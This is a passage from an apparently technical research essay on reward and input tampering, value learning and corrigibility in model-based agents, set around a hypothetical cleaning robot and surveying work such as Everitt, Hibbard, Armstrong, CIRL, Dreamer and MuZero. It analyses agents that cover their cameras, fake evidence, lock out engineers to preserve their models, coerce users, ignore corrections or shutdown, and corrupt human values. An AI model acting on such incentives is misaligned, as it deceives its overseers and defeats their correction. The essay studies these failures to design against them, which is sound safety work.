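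Suppose the designer trained the model only to predict camera pictures, and the cloth stays on once the robot puts it over the camera. Every later picture is black whether the floor is clean or dirty. Leaving the trash out of the belief state never causes a wrong prediction, so training doesn't push the model to keep it there. If the belief state does leave out the trash and the reward function treats that as an empty floor, covering the camera scores 0.

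| What the reward function reads | Clean at every step | Cover the camera and stop |
|---|---|---|
| The camera picture | −20 | 0 |
| A belief state that keeps the ten pieces | −20 | −50 |
| A belief state that drops them, read as an empty floor | −20 | 0 |

Dropping the trash from the belief state doesn't always lead to tampering, because the outcome depends on how the reward function scores a belief that contains no information about the floor. If it counts such a belief as an average of *k* pieces, covering the camera scores −5*k*, so the robot covers the camera only if *k* is below 4. A cautious designer could make the function count ten pieces whenever the belief doesn't specify the number. Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar, a reward function that gives reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. The robot then has a reason to keep the lens clear.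 But the belief state has to represent the floor as unknown, and a network that has merely lost the information about the trash may not do so.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, collects standard results from earlier theory that explain the two cases. If a belief state gives the exact probability of every hidden state, and the agent knows how the environment works, the belief is sufficient for computing the best action under any reward defined on those states. A learned summary that predicts observations well is not guaranteed to be sufficient, because it may merge two situations that have the same future observations but different rewards. The proposal may therefore be less safe in practice than it looks in theory. A hand-written list of hidden states can include a variable for the trash, but a learned state includes one only if something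 in training makes it useful.

Everitt and colleagues likewise require that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. The gridworld with fake diamonds meets this condition because the agent's view is accurate at the start and the agent can clear the fakes later. A model that tracks the real diamond will therefore make better predictions. The robot would meet the condition if the cloth sometimes fell off, or if a scale under the bin or a bump against the wheels gave independent evidence of the trash.

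With a good belief state, the robot also gains nothing by planning to fool itself. If it tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, its record includes the taping, and its belief stays at ten pieces. This assumes that each belief follows from the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation. A robot that could write directly to the memory chip holding its belief would break this assumption. If it predicted what the chip would contain and scored that, writing "no trash" would score 0. Hibbard's formula handles this case better because it scores what the present model implies about the floor, and writing to the chip does not remove the trash.

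### When the predictive model changes

A reward function that takes belief states as input has to decode them, and different models can encode the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that are both 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose state 1 is a clean room, state 2 is a room with ten pieces of trash, and the reward is −10 times the second number in the robot's belief. Under the original model, a belief that the room is probably clean gets −1 and a belief that it is probably dirty gets −9. Under the other model, these rewards are swapped. If the robot switched to the other model while its reward function stayed the same, it would start to prefer dirty rooms. Tampering could cause this switch, but so could ordinary training that improves the model's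 predictions.

A TI-considering robot predicts this change in its behaviour and evaluates it with its current model and reward function. If it expects to leave the room dirty after an update, it locks the door against the engineer who has come to improve its model, just as it locked out the user who wanted to replace its reward program. In Claim 8, Everitt and colleagues state that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The agent could also protect its objective by changing the reward function to match the new encoding, but the claim assumes a fixed reward function.

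According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. It plans as if its current model would choose all its later actions, and the designer must also make it assume that its future selves won't treat their own models as information about the world. Both claims require the predictive model to be private in the sense used earlier for the reward function. A TI-ignoring robot would let the engineer in, but it would leave the trash where it was if nobody then translated the reward function into the new encoding.

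According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function correctly identifies from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If it is wrong about some belief states, the agent can get reward by entering those states. They point out that an agent with no reason to alter its model at least gives the designer a stable encoding to interpret. But most agents that learn while they work will need retraining, which removes that stability.

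Hibbard reached the same conflict by starting from the limits of learned models. A learned model is always an approximation, so a utility function computed from it only approximates what the designer meant. The designer therefore wants the agent to recompute both as its experience grows. But an agent that maximises its present, approximate utility function may calculate that it should remove these updates from its own design. Hibbard's 2012 result that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified doesn't resolve this conflict, because it concerns changes the agent might choose, not updates the designer has built in.

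Hibbard's proposed remedy in the book separates learning from acting. One agent only builds a model and reports it. Another agent then acts, using a utility function computed from that model. The model-builder needs a record that includes actions, or it couldn't learn what actions do. Many separate helper agents supply those actions, each dealing with only one person so that none learns to predict society as a whole. Hibbard proves that the model-builder will report its model accurately. Its only objective is to find the simplest model that fits the record, and the record is complete before it reports, so a false report can't improve its score.

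The designers have some control over the accuracy of the initial utility function because they decide how long the model-builder observes and how much computing power it has. The weakness is that the utility function isn't updated after the report. If a new kind of packaging came into use a year later, the acting robot might not count it as trash. Hibbard prefers a design from later in the book, in which agents also model themselves.

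### Finding the trash in a learned model

All of this assumes that someone has identified which part of the model represents the trash. A designer can't write a utility function over learned hidden states in advance, because the states don't exist until the agent has learned them. Hibbard's solution is to write a description and match it to the model later. In the three-variable example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and it fits exactly one variable, though it could have fitted none or several. Hibbard therefore calls the description a prior assumption about the environment, but expects designers of complex agents to make valid assumptions. His example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent's model to contain matches for both John Smith and his health.

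The robot's model might not represent trash as a single number. It might have separate features for paper and cans, or one feature that covers both trash and toys. The usual way to find out how the model represents trash is to train a *probe*, a small program that predicts a labelled quantity from the model's internal numbers. Suppose people label 1,000 ordinary rooms with the number of pieces on the floor. The camera is uncovered in all of them, so the number on the floor equals the number in the picture. A probe would fit all 1,000 labels whether it read the model's estimate of the floor or its representation of the picture. The two differ only when something blocks the camera. This is the same choice as the one between Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses, but now the designer has to make it. More ordinary rooms would not settle it, but a few rooms with a covered lens would, if someone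 counted the pieces on the floor.

The problem would mostly disappear if designers could read the model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the source code of games and control tasks and had them write programs that choose actions, in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*. In source code, a variable for trash probably has a name, and a designer can check what changes it. The approach works for environments that have source code, so it would not work for a real room.

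Most current robotics research instead uses *latent* world models, which compress camera images into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 score plans directly on the predicted numbers, which resembles Hibbard's proposal. How close the resemblance is depends on what the numbers represent.

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a planner whose designer supplies a picture of the goal. The planner encodes the picture as a latent state and ranks each plan by the squared distance between the plan's predicted final state and the encoded goal. *DWM* (2026) uses the same method where this distance is informative, but uses a learned measure of success for a task where it isn't. Suppose the cleaning robot used the distance method with a picture of an empty floor as its goal. If its latent state encoded only the current picture, taping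 a photograph of an empty floor over the lens would bring the distance close to zero, so the robot would have a reason to tamper with its input even though it scores latent variables.

Other systems try to make the latent state easier to interpret. *FIRM-WM* (2026) reserves part of the state for the quantities that define the goal and leaves the rest for other information the model needs for prediction. A robot built this way could store the number of pieces in a dedicated part of its state. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) trains linear probes to read concepts from the latent state of a small grid world, and applies them to both imagined states and states encoded from real images. Reading imagined states matters for planning, because the robot would need the probes to evaluate the rooms it predicts.

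The closest practical relatives of belief-based reward are *latent safety filters*, which check a robot's planned actions for danger. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier on latent states to recognise failures such as spills, which are hard to express as a formula. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new constraint while the robot is running, and the filter avoids latent states similar to the specified one. These filters depend on the model's predictions, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a model wrongly predicting that the robot would jump from danger to safety.

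*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) provides the best evidence that a latent state can lack the quantity a designer cares about. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. One world model learned from an ordinary colour camera, and another also learned from an infrared camera, which shows temperature. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the filter with only the colour camera failed 85 percent of the time.

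A linear probe on the encoded colour images was right about overheating in 87 percent of cases, but most of the images were safe. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, accuracy fell to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. With both cameras it was 99 percent. A designer who checked the robot's trash probe mainly on ordinary rooms could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

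Kim and colleagues distinguish between hand-specified and learned states, a distinction that also applies to the covered camera. When an engineer lists the state variables by hand, the system has a variable for temperature even if its value is uncertain. A learned state may have no such variable, so the system can't even represent its uncertainty about the temperature. They address this by using the extra sensor during training and only the ordinary camera afterwards, which reduced failures but made the robot more cautious. A cleaning robot could similarly train with a scale under the bin. Requiring its model to predict the weight as well as the picture would encourage it to retain information about the trash after the lens was covered.

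*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares adding safety labels in a classifier on top of a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder beside it. The paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells and measures the *overlap*, the share of safe cases that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. If the overlap is 30 percent, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least 30 percent of safe actions to catch every unsafe one. In a navigation task where obstacles appeared only in the camera image, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter let the robot reach the most goals.

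A separate encoder would also help with retraining, since engineers could update the planner's model without changing the part that recognises trash. But it can recover only information that the world model dropped from the observation. If its only input were the current image, it would receive the same black image whether the floor was clean or dirty. It would need the robot's history to tell the two apart, and so would have to track much of what a belief state tracks.

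None of these experiments gave a planner both a way to falsify its own observations and a reason to do so. They measured whether a latent state contains the necessary information without deliberate interference. Mootz and colleagues use a guarantee that keeps the chance of accepting an unsafe action below a chosen level. For a level of 5 percent, it needs at least 19 unsafe examples that the filter hasn't seen in training, and it assumes that later unsafe actions will come from the same distribution as those examples. A planner that searched for actions the filter misjudges would break that assumption. To test belief-based reward against tampering, experiments would have to let the planner search in this way, cover the camera in some training episodes but not others, and compare the reward with an independent count of the trash.

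The classifier also depends on accurate labels. In the wax experiment, the infrared camera automatically labeled an image as unsafe when the wax looked hot enough. If a film had covered that camera during training, the classifier would have learned the wrong temperatures, and the error would have carried into every later prediction.

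## Learning the objective without an incentive to distort the evidence

Most objectives are harder to write down than a count of trash, and even that count fails if the robot presses all the pieces into one lump. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) identify two problems with hand-written utility functions. Goals such as making people happy are too vague to program, and the designer may not understand the states that a neural network uses to represent the world. Reward avoids both problems because a person can reward a good result without defining it.

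*Value learning*, which Dewey proposed in 2011, is meant to combine the two approaches. The agent tries to maximise a true utility function that it doesn't know, and it treats rewards, answers or corrections as evidence about that function. But the agent's actions affect which evidence it sees, so it can still have an incentive to tamper, by choosing evidence that points to a function that is easier to maximise.

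Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that is uncertain whether losing is bad. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The expected utility of a loss is therefore −1/3, so the program should choose the neutral position. But suppose it can also fix its reward sensor at 1. If it loses and then observes a reward of 1, only the function that scores a loss at +1 fits the evidence. The program can predict that it will then assign that function probability 1, so it values this plan at 1 and chooses to lose and fix the sensor.

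### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* separates the reward a person gives from the reward the agent sees. The person looks at the state *s* and gives an *inner reward* u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. The agent receives the observed reward r = d(u\*(s)), where *d* describes how the sensor transforms the inner reward. An untouched sensor passes the inner reward on unchanged, while a sensor fixed at 1 gives 1 whatever the inner reward is.

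The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B* is an ordinary world model, which gives the probability B(s | a) that action *a* leads to state *s* and the probability B(r | s) of then seeing reward *r*. *C* is a set of beliefs about the true utility function. It starts from a prior C(u), and C(r | s) is the combined probability of all the utility functions that assign *r* to state *s*. In other words, *B* predicts the reward that will come through the sensor, and *C* predicts the reward an honest sensor would show. After seeing a reward, the agent discards every utility function that doesn't assign that reward to that state. It scores an action by

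V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum covers all states, rewards and utility functions. This formula doesn't help by itself. Every utility function that survives the update assigns *r* to the state, so their average is *r*, and the agent is just maximising expected observed reward.

The protection comes from a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state that could follow and every reward *r*,

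B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The chess program's plan breaks this rule. After the loss, *B* assigns probability 1 to seeing a reward of 1, because the program has rigged the sensor, but *C* assigns it only 1/3. To apply the rule, the designer only needs to be able to query the agent's probabilities. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the part of the world model that represents the sensor.

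For any action that satisfies the constraint, the agent's expected belief after the reward equals its present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing milk should. Their theorem follows in one step. The score of an allowed action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

and the observed reward has disappeared from it. The chess program now scores a loss at −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

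A designer could program this last formula directly, using the agent's beliefs at each step. But over several steps, such an agent would have a reason to stop learning, just as the TI-considering robot had a reason to lock the door. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by scoring actions with the beliefs the agent will have after receiving the reward, and by relying on the constraint to remove the incentive to manipulate those beliefs.

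They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3 or always show 3, the maximum. The agents could go straight to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent worked out its prior over ten utility functions from two states known to be honest, and then chose among the allowed actions. Under most settings, the allowed actions led only to states with an honest sensor. The test confirms that the calculation works when someone can write out every state and utility function, a much simpler case than a robot in a room.

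### What the constraint costs

The designer has to supply a prior over utility functions under which *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter suggest estimating this prior from a few situations in which nobody could have tampered with the sensor, as in the experiment, but they do not say how much error the method tolerates. Taken literally, the constraint requires exact agreement, so if *B* gives an honest reward a probability of 0.71 and *C* gives it 0.70, the agent may not take the action that leads to it.

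The choice of candidate utility functions also matters, because the set might include one that values the observed reward itself. That function fits every observation, tampered or not, so no evidence can rule it out, and it assigns its highest utility to tampering. Everitt and Hutter hope that a small enough prior probability would make it harmless.

The constraint can also forbid honest questions. Everitt and Hutter (2018) warn in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that sometimes no policy satisfies a constraint of this kind. Suppose the robot's world model gives a probability of almost one that the user will say "those are toys", while its separate estimate of the objective still gives toys a probability of one half. Asking would shift that estimate in a predictable direction, just as tampering would, so the constraint rules out asking. One remedy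 is to compare the agent's expected belief with the belief it would reach under some default policy, instead of with its present belief.

### Rigging and influencing

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of a learning process using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. By asking, the child may be learning a fact or choosing an answer. The child will adopt whichever career the parent names, and receives a reward of 10 for being a banker or 1 for being a doctor.

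A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible outcomes, is the same under every policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if some feature of the environment settles the reward function and the agent only finds out about it. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function *R* in each environment μ, such that after any complete history *h*

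P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum covers all environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but they can't change μ.

| What the child knows about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | May change the career, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
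| Both will give the same answer, which could be either | None | Uninfluenceable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still permit manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will be assigned white or black by a coin toss, with the objective of making its own side win. Before the toss, it can reverse the objective without changing which side it will play. The objective is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the program does better by reversing the objective, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers only a single action, so it doesn't address manipulation in which the agent reverses the evidence first and exploits it later.

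Riggable learning is worse, because the agent may accept less reward under every objective it could learn. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1. Yet as either a banker or a doctor, the child would be one point better off having asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces this behaviour, and that an agent with an unriggable process never behaves this way.

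They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This result gives limited reassurance because the matching uninfluenceable process may learn about strange objectives. In the example of the child with independent parents, one such objective is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

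### Learning the intended reward function directly

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build uninfluenceable learning. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θ\*) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θ\*) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ\*)

where Θ\* is the reward function the user intends. The agent can't change Θ\*, and it uses data from the user only to estimate it. When it scores a plan, it has to include what it would learn along the way. If it used only its present estimate, it would become a TI-ignoring agent.

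Claim 4 relies on versions of the three assumptions made earlier about reward functions. The user's data must affect the world only through the agent's actions, give the agent no information about how the world responds to those actions, and not be an input to the reward. Under these conditions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

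In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects the diamond. If the world also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, visiting that source would not change the agent's estimate of the goal.

How well it can distinguish these sources depends on its *likelihood*, the probability it gives to each report under each possible objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cleaning robot is 80 percent sure its user wants the ten pieces removed. There is a 20 percent chance that they belong to an art project and should stay, in which case every missing piece costs a point per step. The user has a remote control with a "leave" button, and an honest user sends the right message 90 percent of the time. If the user presses "leave", the probability that the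 pieces should stay becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Now suppose the robot presses the button itself by driving over the remote. The message would arrive whatever the user wanted, so its likelihood is 1 under both objectives, and the probability stays at 0.2. If the designer overlooked this possibility and gave the robot the honest user's likelihood for every message, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion from its own button press.

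| Who presses "leave" | Likelihood if the pieces should stay | Likelihood if they should go | New probability that they should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| The robot, with a correct likelihood | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The robot, with the honest user's likelihood | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The error changes what the robot does. At a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−30) = −22 for cleaning and 0.8 × (−50) = −40 for doing nothing, so the robot cleans. At 0.69, the expected scores are about −27 for cleaning and about −15 for doing nothing, so it leaves the trash on the floor.

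The robot might also press the button on purpose, depending on its design. If one model both predicts and interprets messages, the robot can't expect its beliefs to move in a chosen direction. Everitt and Hutter point out in the 2018 report that a Bayesian agent learns nothing from an event it was already certain of. A robot with a single faulty model might press the button by accident and end up with false beliefs, but it wouldn't be planning to deceive itself. Many systems, though, learn the objective in a separate component. If the planner correctly predicts that the button sends "leave", and the learning component treats every message as genuine, then pressing the button and doing nothing scores about −15. Cleaning scores −22, so the robot presses the button.

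A correct likelihood is hard to specify. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from data how reports depend on that function, and the designer has to supply the relationship. Designers often assume that people usually pick the actions that best serve their goals. But this assumption doesn't describe a message the agent has forged, because no person chose to send it.

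A reward for the present situation fits Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses equally well, so richer data can help. Everitt and Hutter recommend *decoupled* data, which also covers situations other than the present one. For instance, if the user had said the day before that nobody should drive over the remote, the robot could have checked the message against that statement. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much of this data an agent needs.

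### Using the reward function a safe policy would have produced

The other design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed policy that nobody optimised to influence the user, rather than trying to infer what the user really intends. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never turned the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but the message isn't evidence of what they would have written. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes methods with the same aim, including ways to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change that event's probability.

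A *counterfactual reward function* agent predicts two futures. It predicts the states that its plan would produce, and the reward functions Θ̃ that the user would have installed under the safe policy. It then scores the plan by

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θ̃ₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θ̃ₜ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ)

According to Claim 5, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function, under the three original assumptions, is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Suppose that in the rocks-and-diamonds world the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, and that the agent has already learned how the user makes corrections. The agent predicts that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects the diamond.

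Armstrong and colleagues compared this design with ordinary reward learning in a small grid version of the career example. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 reward each turn. It could ask the father, who stood next to it, or the mother, one square further away. If it asked neither, it treated both careers as equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues counted the mother's answer as correct because going to her was the safe policy. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up.

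| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

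When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer but avoids receiving it, because an answer would lower its score. When the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent wastes four turns going to ask her, while the counterfactual agent predicts her answer and goes straight to the money.

If people respond the same way in the real and the imagined world, the agent can learn from experience how they respond, so this design doesn't need a hand-written likelihood. It does need a good safe policy. As Everitt and Hutter note, the agent can't ask for a particular piece of information and have the answer count. It gets that information only if the safe policy would have led to a situation in which the user provides it. If the cleaning robot's safe policy is to wait by the door, the user may never mention the art project. A more active policy would draw out more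 information but also have more influence on what the user says.

### Coercion and ignored corrections

Under Claims 4 and 5, the agent has a motive to gather information, which Claim 3 ruled out for TI-ignoring agents. Everitt and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since an agent should want to understand its task, but they acknowledge that it might forcefully interrogate the user. For the robot with the remote control, an immediate answer that removed all doubt would raise the expected score from −22 to 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = −16. The gain is the same whether the user answers willingly or because the robot is blocking the door. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't prevent this, because the robot is only getting the answer sooner, not changing it. To prevent it, the objective would have to include the user's wish to be left alone, which the robot may not have learned yet.

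Both kinds of agent may also ignore genuine corrections. Suppose the user sees the robot throw away a toy and tells it to stop. Under the safe policy of waiting by the door, the robot would never have touched the toy and the user would have said nothing, so a counterfactual agent may disregard the correction. A direct learner disregards any correction that is uninformative under its likelihood. Everitt and colleagues reply that ignoring a mistaken correction does no harm, but accept that a wrong likelihood can make the agent misjudge which corrections are mistaken.

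Whether an agent that learns its objective will accept being shut down depends on the details of the design and the situation. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a form of direct learning, the agent learns its objective from what a person does, so it can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the agent may still ignore a shutdown command if the person is likely to choose badly. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the agent knows everything the person has observed, which would not hold if the person had seen a child crawling behind the robot and the robot had not.

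*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, since checking an entire prior is much harder. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise keeps safety separate from the task. It argues that no single reward function can guarantee that an agent maximising its discounted sum will meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can rewire its rewards or be shut down. It instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, with the task last.

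As a different fallback, Everitt and colleagues propose making an uninfluenceable learner TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process. The user could then replace a faulty process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The proposal partly addresses this warning, but it leaves the learning process as exposed to accidents as the TI-ignoring robot's reward program.

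### When the agent can change what people value

Direct learning assumes that the agent cannot change the intended reward function. If people's values determine that function, an agent that can change those values can change its objective. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. For example, an agent could make existing people easier to please or create new people who are.

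Hibbard's agent evaluates a course of events by simulating how people would rate it. If it uses their values as they change over time, it can get higher ratings by changing those values. The designer could instead have it use everyone's values from a particular date, and move the date forward on a schedule. But the agent plans with the values it currently uses, so it might remove the schedule to keep them.

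Hibbard's solution is to use people's values from just before each action, and to give the action a value of 0 if it makes people more generous. The agent compares two ratings of the same events:

δ(n) = rating by people at time *n* − rating by people just before the action

Suppose the user would have rated a half-cleaned room at 0.4 out of 1, but the robot persuades the user that mess is charming, and the user rates it at 0.9 instead. The difference, δ(n), is 0.5, so persuading the user earns nothing. Under the strictest version of the rule, δ(n) may not be positive at any later time. Two looser versions require only that the sum of the differences, or a sum that gives later times more weight, is not positive. The rule makes no exception for changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy music.

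The agent can apply the rule only to past actions, because it has to see how people's ratings changed. It learns from these cases to predict the value of its next action. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the resulting model will prevent every future action that corrupts human values, and expects designers to rely on statistical confidence instead. For example, a robot that scored 0 for persuading its user to like mess would still have to work out that the same rule applies to putting a sedative in the user's coffee.

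## When the planner's evaluator is trained on the reward signal

A designer who writes an evaluator by hand can decide whether it counts the trash on the floor or the trash in the picture. Most existing model-based agents instead learn to predict the reward signal and use those predictions to score imagined futures. What their evaluator counts therefore depends on the rewards the agent has received.

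### How Dreamer scores imagined futures

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn mostly from imagined experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Researchers still use it as a reference point. For example, *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors, treats it as the representative framework for model-based reinforcement learning.

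Dreamer has three neural networks, which it trains at the same time from stored experience. The *world model* turns each observation into a compact state with two parts, a memory *h* and a summary *z* of the latest observation. It learns to predict the next summary from the memory, and from the same state it also learns to redraw the observation, to predict whether the episode will continue and to predict the reward. The part that predicts reward is the *reward predictor*. Its contribution to the training loss is

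−ln p(r | h, z)

where *r* is the reward that the agent received. This number is small if the predictor gave that reward a high probability, so training pushes the predictor towards the observed reward.

The second network, the *critic*, learns a value function. Starting from a stored state, the world model imagines a sequence of up to 16 steps, and the reward predictor gives each one a reward r̂. The critic then learns to predict the return

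Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ [(1 − λ) vₜ + λ Rₜ₊₁]

Here *v* is the critic's estimate of later reward, which covers all reward beyond the last imagined step. λ balances that estimate against the predicted rewards, and γ is 0.997. The full formula also allows for episodes that end early. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on stored sequences with real rewards, but give these less weight.

The third network, the *actor*, chooses the actions in the imagined sequences and learns to choose those with high returns. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead, because it has done its planning during training. If the cleaning robot's reward predictor predicts a reward of 0 for a black picture, and its world model predicts that the cloth makes the picture black, the actor could learn to cover the camera before the robot has ever picked up the cloth.

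The newer Dreamer 4 also learns to predict reward. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of it in which the reward predictor has access to everything in the world model, but the model's other parts don't have access to the components that feed the predictor.

### How MuZero searches

MuZero plans each time it has to choose an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that it matched the earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given their rules, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

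MuZero turns past observations into a hidden state. For any action it considers, the model predicts an immediate reward and the next hidden state, and from each hidden state it predicts a value and a set of promising actions. A tree search uses these predictions to explore sequences of actions, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The search scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted value at its end.

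Training then corrects the predictions. The target for the reward prediction is the reward that the agent observed. The target for the value is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where the *u*'s are the next *n* observed rewards and ν is the search's estimate of what follows. MuZero also trains its predictions of promising actions to match the actions that the search preferred. The search therefore both chooses actions and provides training targets, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains.

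MuZero combines a learned reward predictor with a learned value function, and it can tamper even when one of them is right. Suppose a robot with this design has a reward predictor that counts the trash on the floor, but its value function predicts no more negative rewards whenever the camera image shows no trash. If the robot looks one step ahead, covering the camera scores −10 + 0 = −10, which is better than −20 for cleaning. If it looks three steps ahead, covering the camera scores −30 + 0 = −30, so it cleans instead. A longer search relies more on the reward predictor and less on the value function.

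MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and action. It doesn't have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) applies a similar idea to Dreamer. Its agent learns its state by predicting rewards, values and its own past actions, and it ignores irrelevant background videos that DreamerV3 models. But a model that keeps only what predicts reward can lose track of the trash once a cloth covers the cleaning robot's lens, just as a model trained only to predict images can.

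### Between the two planners

The reward-maximising planner and the current-reward-function agent that Everitt and colleagues compare are a useful scale for these systems.

Dreamer and MuZero resemble the current-reward-function agent in how they compare plans. MuZero searches with its current networks, and Dreamer computes imagined returns with its current reward predictor. Neither predicts how an action would change its networks and then scores the outcome with the changed networks. Like a TI-ignoring agent, they also ignore these changes when predicting their own later actions.

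A current-reward-function agent can apply its actual reward function to a predicted state of the room, but Dreamer and MuZero have only a learned approximation of that function, trained to match whatever reward the agent receives. If the robot's training data include episodes with a covered camera, an evaluator that fits those data gives covering the camera the same score as a reward-maximising planner would.

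| Agent | Scores a predicted room with | Score for covering before any covered episode | Score after learning from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising planner with an accurate model | The reward signal it predicts | 0 | 0 |
| Dreamer or MuZero | A learned imitation of the reward signal | Depends on what the imitation has picked up | 0, if it fits the new data |
| Current-reward-function agent that counts trash on the floor | Its present reward function | −50 | −50 |

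The position of a Dreamer-type agent on this scale can therefore change during its life, although nobody has changed its design.

### What the objection in the thread established

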